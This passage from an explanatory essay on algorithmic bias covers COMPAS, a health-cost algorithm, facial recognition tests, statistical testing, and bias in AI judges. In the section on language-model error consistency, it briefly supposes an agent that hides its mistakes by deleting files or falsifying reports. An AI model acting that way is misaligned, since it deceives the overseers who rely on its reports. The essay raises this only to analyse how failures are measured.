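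Suppose the program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.4.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.27 |

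In both groups, 60% of the people flagged are arrested again, but people with no new arrest are much more likely to have been flagged in the first group. When base rates differ, no program can have the same positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate and false negative rate (FNR) in both groups unless it never flags anyone wrongly. In Broward County, the difference in base rates explains most of the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had matched its overall PPV of 0.61 and FNR of 0.37 in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%.

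Zhai and Krajcik conclude that COMPAS raised "fairness concerns, instead of bias", because its scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants and no program could satisfy both sides. In support, they write incorrectly that white defendants labeled low-risk were more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with similar scores. In ProPublica's data, 29% of white defendants with low scores had a new arrest, compared with 35% of Black defendants with low scores. Zhai and Krajcik may have confused this measure with the false negative rate, which is the share of people with a new arrest who had low scores.

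The impossibility also doesn't show that only one of the standards concerns bias. Someone who has promised to be in two places at noon has made two promises, even though they can't keep both. False positive rates compare the scores with the same arrest records as calibration does, so they also measure deviation from ground truth. Zhai and Krajcik would need another reason to reject them as a test of bias.

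*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. One in five of the Bs should have been an A. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A, and the second has 10.

| | First section | Second section |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs that should have been As | 2 | 4 |
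| Share of A papers that got a B | 10% | 40% |

The teacher graded both sections in the same way, so an A paper that got a B in the second section would probably have got a B in the first too. The student who wrote it can complain about the mistake, but not about unfairness to the section, even though A students in the second section were four times as likely to suffer this error. Long adds that if defendants with high scores received money instead of detention, equal false positive rates would require Black defendants to score higher than white defendants to qualify. It would be strange to say that fairness requires this.

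Long persuades me that unequal false positive rates are not proof of bias but, as Long accepts, the argument does not show that COMPAS is fair.

 

Many people also think injustice in the criminal justice system contributed to the difference in arrests. The example leaves this out, because nobody thinks injustice is why the second section had more B papers.

Unequal false positive rates can also create a disparity in sentences, whether or not that disparity counts as bias. If a high score adds a year to a defendant's sentence, Chouldechova's formulas imply that Black defendants who would not be rearrested serve about eleven weeks longer on average than white defendants who would not be rearrested.

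Long's argument also does not separate bias from fairness, because Long defends calibration as a requirement of fairness. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with that score would be wrong about 20% of the white defendants and 40% of the Black defendants. The scores would be biased because they overstated the risk for Black defendants, and using them would be unfair for the same reason.

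By this standard, COMPAS did worse on sex than on race. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with scores of 8 to 10 reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that COMPAS showed little racial bias as a predictor of rearrest, which is narrower than Zhai and Krajcik's conclusion.

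### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that helps choose these patients. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they were above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

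The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The algorithm was calibrated against recorded costs, just as COMPAS was against recorded arrests.

The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same scores. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had less access to care, trusted it less, or received worse treatment from doctors.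 An accurate forecast of their costs therefore underestimated how ill they were.

To see how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. Among the patients automatically identified for extra care, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

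A hospital could probably not achieve a change this large, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year that the algorithm was trying to predict. The researchers also trained new algorithms to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions is less useful to a hospital that mainly wants to save money, because the group chosen by predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by predicted cost.

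The right standard depends on what the program is for. The algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, which makes illness a better standard than cost. Zhai and Krajcik object that the scores reflected both illness and the ability to afford care, and that doctors misread them as measures of illness alone. That may affect who is to blame, but the scores still deviated from the patients' needs.

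*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the problem as a mismatch between the target and its proxy (the thing measured in its place), not as "model bias in the conventional sense". *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls the same problem label bias. Both papers would still have developers check whether cost is a suitable substitute for need.

Counting chronic conditions isn't a perfect standard either. Patients usually need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so people with poor access to care may have unrecorded illnesses. If these were more common among Black patients, the real gap in health was larger than the study found.

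### When the ground truth is unreliable

COMPAS has a similar problem, because an arrest is not the same as an offense. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people with no new arrest may have reoffended. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, tests that rely on arrest records will be misleading.

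Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each and 500 people in each group reoffend, but the police arrest 400 of the reoffenders in one group and 300 in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are 40% and 30%. A program calibrated to these records will rate the first group as riskier, although both reoffend equally often. Testing the program on more arrest records won't reveal the mistake. Finding it would require another source, such as a survey in which people report their own offenses, which would have its own errors.

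Clerical mistakes can also distort the ground truth. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. But if those rates stayed exactly the same, Chouldechova's identity implies that the positive predictive value for all defendants would fall from 61% to about 52%. The mistake can therefore matter much more when the standard is predictive value than when it is error rates.

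Sometimes the categories used to record data are at fault. Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025), in *Bias by Design*, looked for bias in data that a Spanish research project had collected to develop AI for diseases of old age. A study of hearing loss recorded participants' occupations, which matter because some workplaces are noisy, but its standard list had no category for homemakers. When the researchers added one, 35% of the women and none of the men belonged in it. A program trained on the original records would have learned from wrong or missing occupations for those women.

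Software can help find such problems. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool called AEquity. Its developers tested it on the health-cost case, using 1,024 patients (3% of the available data) to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible outcomes to predict. They report that even small samples were enough to identify the outcome that minimized bias. But such a tool can only compare the outcomes people give it, so someone must first suspect that cost is a poor measure of need.

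### Accurate predictions of an unjust reality

The hardest case is when the ground truth is correct but unjust. Suppose employers in some industry pay women 10% less than men for the same work. A program predicts a salary of $100,000 for a male engineer and $90,000 for an equally qualified female engineer, and such predictions are right on average.

Zhai and Krajcik ask whether an AI is biased when it accurately predicts something unjust. They propose that bias requires a deviation from ground truth, and by that definition the AI is not biased. This definition has practical advantages. A regulator looking for underpaid women needs accurate salary predictions, and a program altered to predict equal salaries would hide the underpayment. Waters and Honenberger likewise consider asymmetries in a dataset desirable when the dataset is supposed to represent an asymmetrical reality.

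The other answer is that the program deviates from a moral norm, here equal pay for equal work. If an employer uses the predictions to set salary offers, the woman will get $10,000 less for the same job. Zajko argues that such systems are conservative, in that they preserve the existing social order, and that developers can use "biased data" as an excuse to treat inequality as someone else's problem. On Kelly's account, the program is biased if the norm it violates is genuine.

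The two answers in this example are compatible because they concern different outputs. The prediction matches the true value, while the salary offer violates the norm. Similarly, the health-risk algorithm forecast costs accurately, but using its forecasts to allocate care was unfair to patients whose illnesses had cost less to treat.

They are harder to reconcile when the predicted outcome is exactly what the user cares about, as with the lender whose program correctly learns that people with certain surnames miss more payments. If those people have lower incomes because of past discrimination, someone who calls the refusals biased can argue that victims of an injustice should not be harmed by it again. Someone who disagrees can acknowledge the injustice but say that the government, not the lender, should remedy it.

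Moral claims of this kind can sometimes be made more precise. As with medical tests, the best threshold for detaining defendants depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Long suggests that detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them even if the risk scores are accurate. But two defendants with the same risk could then be treated differently because of their race, and people who think fairness requires the same threshold for everyone would call that bias.

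Some of the strongest critics of these systems prefer not to talk about bias. Zajko points out that reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression, and recommends using sociological terms for inequality instead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a related objection, that the abstract term "algorithmic bias" makes racism and misogyny sound like accidental technical faults. Critics who speak of inequality can object to an accurate prediction without showing that it deviates from any standard.

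## Second test: is the error systematic?

In June 2015, software engineer Jacky Alciné found that the new Google Photos app had put pictures of a Black friend in a folder labeled "gorillas". Alciné posted a screenshot, and the mistake became one of the most cited examples of AI bias. The label was wrong, so it meets the criterion of deviation. Zhai and Krajcik call the mistake deplorable but classify it as an error, not a bias, because one case can't establish that such errors systematically affect a particular group.

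A screenshot proves little by itself. If an app with millions of users gave absurd labels to one in 10,000 of them, regardless of race, it would still produce hundreds of absurd labels, and people would mostly share the insulting ones. International Business Times' *Google racist blunder* quotes the Google engineer Yonatan Zunger as saying that the software had previously tagged people of all races as dogs.

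But the mislabeled folder held over 80 of Alciné's photos, all from one concert, according to *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021). The app was not failing at everything, since it had labeled his airplanes, skyscrapers and bikes correctly, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. The 80 photos show that the mistake recurred for one or two people on one evening. They are very weak evidence of how the app labeled other Black people, because the pictures had so much else in common.

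One error can still be good evidence of a pattern if it reveals a cause that will keep operating. Someone who gets a wrong weight from a scale and then finds a bent spring doesn't need a hundred more readings to expect more errors. NDTV reported that Zunger told Alciné image recognition could fail because of obscured faces and "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting". If the app handled dark skin badly, it probably made more mistakes about other dark-skinned people too. But Zunger was suggesting an explanation, not reporting a test, and poor contrast doesn't explain why the app chose "gorilla" over other wrong labels. Alciné asked what pictures of people Google had used in training, and those pictures might also have been the cause.

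Google could have investigated by counting how often the app gave animal labels to Black people and to white people. Metz notes that the easiest fix was to remove the category. OECD's *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address Racial Bias* (2023) records that Google's and Apple's photo apps had stopped recognizing gorillas. This prevents the insult, but also keeps outsiders from measuring how often the software would make the mistake. The error was probably systematic, though the public evidence doesn't establish that. The evidence doesn't support calling the case pseudo AI bias either, since a lack of evidence for a pattern doesn't show that the error was random.

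### Tests of face software

The gorilla case involved photo labeling, which is a different task from those in the facial recognition tests often mentioned with it. In photo labeling, a program names what is in a picture. In gender classification, it predicts whether a face is a man's or a woman's, and in identity matching, it estimates whether two pictures show the same person. A program can perform badly on a group in one of these tasks and well in another.

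Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial gender classification services. Metz reports that the services misidentified the sex of lighter-skinned men about 1% of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was about 21% for Microsoft's service and 35% for IBM's. In a later study by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, Amazon's service mistook 31% of darker-skinned women for men and misclassified no lighter-skinned men. An Amazon executive objected that the test did not match how the service was meant to be used. This objection is a reason not to extend the results to identity matching, which police mainly want, but it does not undermine the results for gender classification.

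The US National Institute of Standards and Technology measures false matches in two ways. For one-to-one comparison, it counts how many pairs of photos of different people the software scores as similar enough to match. For one-to-many search, it searches a database for people who are not in it and counts the searches that return anyone. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. ID Tech reports that African American women were more likely than other groups to be falsely matched in one-to-many searches.

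The UK's National Physical Laboratory has since tested several systems that police use or plan to use. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the planned replacement, and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. All three tests used the same 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from acting agencies, and about 180,000 custody photos.

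These systems give each pair of faces a similarity score and report a match if the score passes a threshold. The table shows how often each system wrongly reported a match for a volunteer who was not in the database, at a threshold low enough to produce a useful number of errors.

| System and threshold | All | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
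| Cognitec, 0.8 | 2.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Idemia, 2010 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Corsight, 40 | 2.9% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Black women had the highest rate with every system. The differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for Cognitec and Corsight, which means chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large. They were not significant for Idemia.

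Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more people who are in the database. At 0.9, Cognitec made no false matches, but it missed 13% of the Black, 9% of the white and 2% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, Idemia made no errors in 3,513 searches for someone in the database and 3,914 searches for someone who was not.

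The laboratory's 2023 test of a fourth system, made by NEC, had a similar result. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Black volunteers had significantly more false positives at low thresholds, and that nobody had any at 0.64 or above. The agreement among four companies' systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because the laboratory collected its volunteers' pictures for the NEC test and reused them for the others. If a few of the 60 Black women happened to resemble people in the custody photos, several systems might mistake the same few. NIST's earlier finding is valuable because it concerned the same group but came from different photos.

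### What has to recur

Whether an error is systematic depends on what is repeated. A tester can give a program new inputs, run it again on the same inputs, or retrain it on new data, and an error may be systematic under one of these kinds of repetition but not another.

Suppose a photo program is tested on 1,000 pictures, 500 of Black people and 500 of white people. It mislabels 30 of them, including 20 pictures of Black people.

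| What the tester repeats | Which pictures the program gets wrong | Errors on pictures of Black and white people |
|---|---|---|
| The same program on the same pictures | The same 30 | 20 and 10 |
| The same program on new pictures | About 30 of the new ones | About 20 and 10 |
| Training on new examples, then the same test | A mostly different 30 | About 20 and 10 |

Each individual mistake recurs whenever the tester reruns the program, but whether it recurs after retraining is mostly random. The gap between the groups is systematic in every row. If the gap had instead come from an accident in the training examples, a retrained program might have made 12 errors on pictures of Black people and 18 on pictures of white people. The original program would still be biased, because it would keep making more mistakes about Black people, but the method used to make it would not be biased.

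Which kind of repetition matters depends on the decision. A chatbot user who can ask again cares whether the error recurs when the same question is rerun. A police force that uses one fixed program on thousands of strangers cares whether it recurs with new people. A developer considering buying more training data needs to know whether it remains after retraining. The Cognitec results apply to version 5.5, although Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that version 5.9 was already current. Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias, which is relevant to new buyers but not to people already affected by version 5.5.

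New inputs can also mean new pictures of the same person or pictures of new people. At a threshold of 55, the Corsight system gave seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks past the cameras. All seven involved just three volunteers, and the group rates imply that five came from one Black woman, who took about ten walks. The error was clearly systematic for her, but five alerts from one person are hardly more informative about Black women in general than one alert would be. The 80 photos in Alciné's folder had the same limitation. Friedman and Nissenbaum's random glitch in a credit record is the opposite case, an error that may affect one applicant for years but does not recur for similar people.

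### Comparing error rates

Before collecting results, a tester should write down which groups to compare and which kind of error to count. Otherwise it is too easy to search through many gaps and report the largest. The choice of error matters a great deal. In the Cognitec test, Black men had a low rate of false matches at 0.8 and the highest rate of misses at 0.9.

Suppose the tester decides to compare false matches in two groups, using 10,000 images of different people from each, and finds 30 errors in one group and 10 in the other. The rates are 0.3% and 0.1%. If the groups really had the same rate, the best estimate of it would be 40/20,000, or 0.2%. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance would then produce:

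standard error = √[0.002 × 0.998 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)] ≈ 0.00063

z = (0.003 − 0.001)/0.00063 ≈ 3.2

The z-score is the number of standard errors in the observed gap. Chance alone produces a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction in 5% of tests, which is the usual limit for calling a result significant. It produces a z-score as large as this one in about one test in 650. The tester should also report a confidence interval for the gap. Here the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 32 extra errors per 10,000 images, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

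Small tests tend to make software look fair. With 500 images from each group, the same true rates would produce an average of 1.5 errors in one group and 0.5 in the other. In almost four out of ten such tests, the group with three times the error rate would have no more errors than the other group. Fewer than one test in a hundred would show a significant difference. The tester would need about 7,800 images from each group to have an 80% chance of finding one.

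This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent, but errors on several pictures of the same person usually are not. The 60 Black women in the Cognitec test supplied roughly 590 searches. If those searches were independent, the standard error of the 9.9% false match rate would be about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reports 2.6, probably because certain women accounted for many of the errors. The 590 searches therefore provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones, and recruiting more women would reduce the standard error much more than taking more photos of the same women.

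Testers who make many comparisons need a stricter limit. If there are no real differences, 20 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. The laboratory considered such corrections unnecessary for Cognitec, but it made 12 main comparisons in its report, for which the limit would be about 0.4%. The differences in false matches by ethnicity, and between Black women and Black men, would easily meet that limit. The difference between women and men would not, because chance would produce a gap that large 2.5% of the time. The difference by age, at 0.5%, would narrowly miss it. However, a stricter limit also makes testers miss more real differences.

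### When a test finds nothing

A test that finds no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a rate near 1% is still plausible after a perfect score. In general, the highest plausible rate after n independent trials without an error is about 3/n.

For Idemia's 3,914 searches, 3/n is less than 0.1%. But the searches involved only 60 Black women, so the software could still make false matches for up to 5% of Black women. The laboratory also found the perfect range of thresholds by looking at the scores from this test, and there may be no such range for new photos.

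The size of the database also matters. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million images, over 100 times as many as in the test. In the Corsight report, the laboratory assumes that rare false matches increase in proportion to the number of images. On that assumption, a rate of one false match in 100,000 searches of the test database, which the test would almost certainly have missed, would become about one in 1,000 searches of the police database. That would be up to 25 false matches a month, though officers check the results before acting on them.

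Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that groups have equal rates. The laboratory judges Corsight "equitable" at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not significant, although it acknowledges that seven false alerts were too few to reveal any. By this rule, a smaller test would make the system more likely to pass. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts and the differences were significant. Every false alert at 55 is also a false alert at 50, so there is no obvious reason for the pattern to disappear at the higher threshold. False alerts do become rarer, however. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expects one for every 5,700 people who pass by at 55, compared with one for every 1,900 at 50.

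Essex Police uses this system at a threshold of 55 and commissioned a second test from the University of Cambridge. Computer Weekly reports that the study found the system was significantly more likely to recognize Black people who were on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory found a similar pattern, with the system recognizing 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the differences among the six groups it compared were not statistically significant. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes both results and concludes that this threshold is equitable, with "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes".

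The two studies don't really conflict. Two tests that find the same pattern are better evidence for it than one, even if only one of them is significant. The laboratory's conclusion also depends on which test it used. Comparing only its figures for Black men and white men gives a z-score of about 3.1, which would be narrowly significant even after correcting for all 15 possible pairs of groups.

The cause of the gap is less certain. More Black volunteers attended on the day at Piccadilly Circus when the system recognized 93% of people (compared with 84% on its worst day), so the gap may partly reflect lighting or camera positions. A better test would have divided each group evenly among the locations.

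Records from real deployments are even harder to interpret. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that ten of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were false. If these ten had involved two equally large groups with equal error rates, a split of seven to three or more uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. When errors are this rare, tracing their causes may be more useful than counting them. Essex Police attributes its four recorded false alerts to poor-quality images and says the system now rejects such images automatically.

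### Repeated answers from language models

Language models often give different answers to the same question, which makes it possible to measure bias and variance without retraining them. Hägele and colleagues did this to find out whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They kept each model fixed and usually collected at least 30 answers to every question, changing the random seed each time. For multiple-choice questions they also varied the examples in the prompt. Their main measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

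error-incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency.

The measure is easiest to understand for programming. Suppose a model repeatedly tries to fix a piece of software, and its code passes a particular automatic check in 75% of attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25 below the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.0625. The variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The two add up to 0.25, and error-incoherence is the variance's share of that total, 75%, which equals the pass rate. For a single check, error-incoherence is therefore the chance that the model would pass on another attempt after failing once.

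For multiple-choice questions, the model assigns a probability to each option. Hägele and colleagues split the error in these probabilities in the same way, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They report that other measures gave similar results.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing software, and answering questions about how the model would behave in safety-related situations. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

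Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer answers were considerably less consistent, although their average accuracy was similar.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest ones, their errors were about as inconsistent or more so, though this trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew.

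Averaging several answers reduced the variance but not the bias, as statistical theory predicts. Instructing models to reason for longer also made errors slightly more consistent for every model but Sonnet 4. This differs from the result for longer answers, perhaps because a larger allowance for reasoning could give a model more chances to correct itself, whereas an unusually long answer may be a sign that it is struggling.

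Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This inference calls for caution because error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If moving to a larger model cuts squared bias from 30 to 6 and variance from 10 to 6, error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%. The researchers also did not test what causes the trends, and the models date from 2025.

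The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives matched those answers fairly well. They worry that bias would dominate in more capable models if developers trained them towards the wrong objective. A bad goal could also produce varied behavior. An agent that always tries to hide its mistakes might delete a file one day and falsify a report the next, and a measure based on outcomes could count much of this variation as variance.

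Repeating the same question also can't show whether a model treats groups differently. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects each qualified woman in 30% of runs and each qualified man in 10%. Error-incoherence would be 70% for the women and 90% for the men, so most of the error would count as variance. Yet a company that runs the program once for each applicant would reject qualified women at three times the rate of qualified men. If the runs are independent, taking the majority verdict of five would reduce the rates to about 16% and 1%, but most of the gap would remain.

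## Third test: does the error lean one way?

The third criterion is a tendency to err in one direction, so a tester has to record the sign of each error as well as its size. Suppose three programs grade essays out of 100, with examiners' marks as the standard. A negative error means the program's mark was too low. The table shows each program's errors on four essays from each of two groups.

| Program | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Average error, A | Average error, B |
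|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −4, −6, −4, −6 | −6, −4, −6, −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Partial | −5, +5, −5, +5 | −4, −6, −6, −4 | 0 | −5 |
| Erratic | +5, −5, −5, +5 | −5, +5, +5, −5 | 0 | 0 |

Each program's errors average five points in size, so a tester who ignored their signs would see no difference between the programs. Strict has a statistical bias, but it marks both groups down equally. Partial leans against B by five points, which is the difference between the two groups' average errors. Erratic doesn't lean either way. A real test would need far more than four essays from each group.

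An error that leans the same way for every group can still affect the groups differently. If the essays compete for a prize, Strict will hardly change the ranking. With a pass mark of 50, Strict will fail many essays that deserve slightly more, and the group with more of those essays will have more wrongly failed. This creates a disparity even though Strict marks neither group more harshly.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found both kinds of lean by comparing AI ratings of résumés with and without names. One version of Google's Gemini gave an underqualified candidate a lower rating if the résumé had a name, whether a man's or a woman's. One version of DeepSeek raised its rating of a human-resources candidate only for women's names. Without the nameless résumés, the researchers could have seen that DeepSeek rated women higher than men, but not whether it was raising the women's ratings or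 lowering the men's.

### Order bias in AI judges

When a program's outputs are choices, a tester can count which way they go. AI developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers. To find out whether the order of the answers matters, they can show the judge each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. Suppose a judge gives these results for 200 pairs:

| The judge's choice | Pairs |
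|---|---|
| The same answer in both orders | 136 |
| Whichever answer came first | 48 |
| Whichever answer came second | 16 |

In each of the 136 consistent pairs, the judge picked the first position once and the second position once, so these pairs don't favor either position. Only the other 64 bear on the question. If the judge had no lean, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, so about 32 would favor the first position. The standard error of that count is √(64 × ½ × ½), or 4:

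z = (48 − 32)/4 = 4

Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 tests. The lean is also large enough to make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose each model wins 68 of the consistent pairs. If a developer always showed the same model's answer first, that model would win 68 + 48 = 116 of the 200 comparisons, or 58%.

The judge contradicted itself on 32% of the pairs, but that figure would be the same if the 64 pairs had split evenly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports only this kind of figure as "positional bias", ranging from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama 3 8B. A judge that picked at random would contradict itself on half the pairs, or two-thirds if it could also call a tie. So the order must have affected Llama's choices, but the rate doesn't show which position gained. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement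 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) names the two measures separately, using "position consistency" for how stable the choices are after a swap and "preference fairness" for how far they favor one position.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, counted the directions for three models that compared summaries:

| Judge | Chose the first summary in both orders | Chose the second summary in both orders | Share favoring the second |
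|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 99.9% |

Claude Haiku's lean is extreme. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek as effectively neutral because their statistical model's estimate of its lean is close to zero. But a split of 68 to 38 gives a z-score of 2.9 if the pairs are independent, so DeepSeek may well have a small lean in the same direction.

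In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The opposite results suggest that a judge's lean depends on the task or the wording of the instructions as well as on the model. Developers should therefore test a judge on the kind of comparison they will use it for. They can also run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as ties. This removes the advantage of position but doubles the number of judgments and produces more ties.

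### Self-preference

An AI judge may also favor its own answers. A high rating for its own work doesn't prove this, because the work may be good or the judge may be lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, allow for both possibilities. They consider only requirements that an answer failed to meet, and count how often the judge wrongly says that it met them:

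self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes)/(average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge that passes 30% of its own failed outputs and 30% of other models' failed outputs is lenient, but it shows no self-preference because the ratio of the two rates is 1. If it passes only 20% of the other models' failed outputs, the ratio is 1.5, which shows self-preference.

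On programming problems, where automatic tests show whether the code works, the ratio was about 1 for Gemma 3 12B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged about 97% of the individual tests correctly, so its high ratio may reflect a small number of mistakes. Some judges were harder on themselves, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which had a ratio of 0.71 when assessing medical conversations. The standard there was the majority verdict of five AI judges, which is less reliable than a software test.

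A high ratio may also arise because a model's own failures come from questions it found hard, and it may judge any answer to those questions badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave an average probability of 35% that its own wrong answers were better than a rival's correct ones. The average was about 29% for other models' wrong answers, so only about six percentage points were self-preference.

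In reproductions of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. However, Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models older than GPT-5, and Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for question difficulty and judge quality. Some self-preference is therefore probably real, but many earlier estimates were too high.

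### Larger errors without a direction

Sometimes a program makes larger errors for one group but doesn't lean either way. For example, its forecasts of men's incomes might be off by about $2,000 and its forecasts of women's incomes by about $6,000, with equal numbers too high and too low. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to find the cause of such gaps. They imagine training the same kind of model on many different samples and split each group's average error into three parts:

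average error = outcome noise + bias + variance

The gap between two groups is then the sum of the gaps in the three parts, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| Part | What it measures | Why it may be larger for one group | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | How much outcomes vary among people with identical records | The records omit facts that matter more for that group | Record more facts about each person |
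| Bias | How far the model's typical prediction is from the best one the records allow | The model is too simple to fit that group | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | How much predictions change from one training sample to another | The sample contains few members of that group | Collect more examples |

For numerical predictions, the error is squared, and the three parts add up. For yes-or-no predictions, variance sometimes reduces the error, because a model whose typical answer is wrong will be right when it gives the other answer.

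The bias term has no sign. If a model's typical prediction is $3,000 too high for half the women and $3,000 too low for the other half, the bias term for women is large even though their average error is zero. A gap in this term between groups shows that the model fits one group worse, but not that its errors lean against that group.

Chen and colleagues used census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this gap by 40%, which suggests that much of it came from variance. They estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. More detailed job categories might help there, because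 the existing ones may explain men's salaries better than women's.

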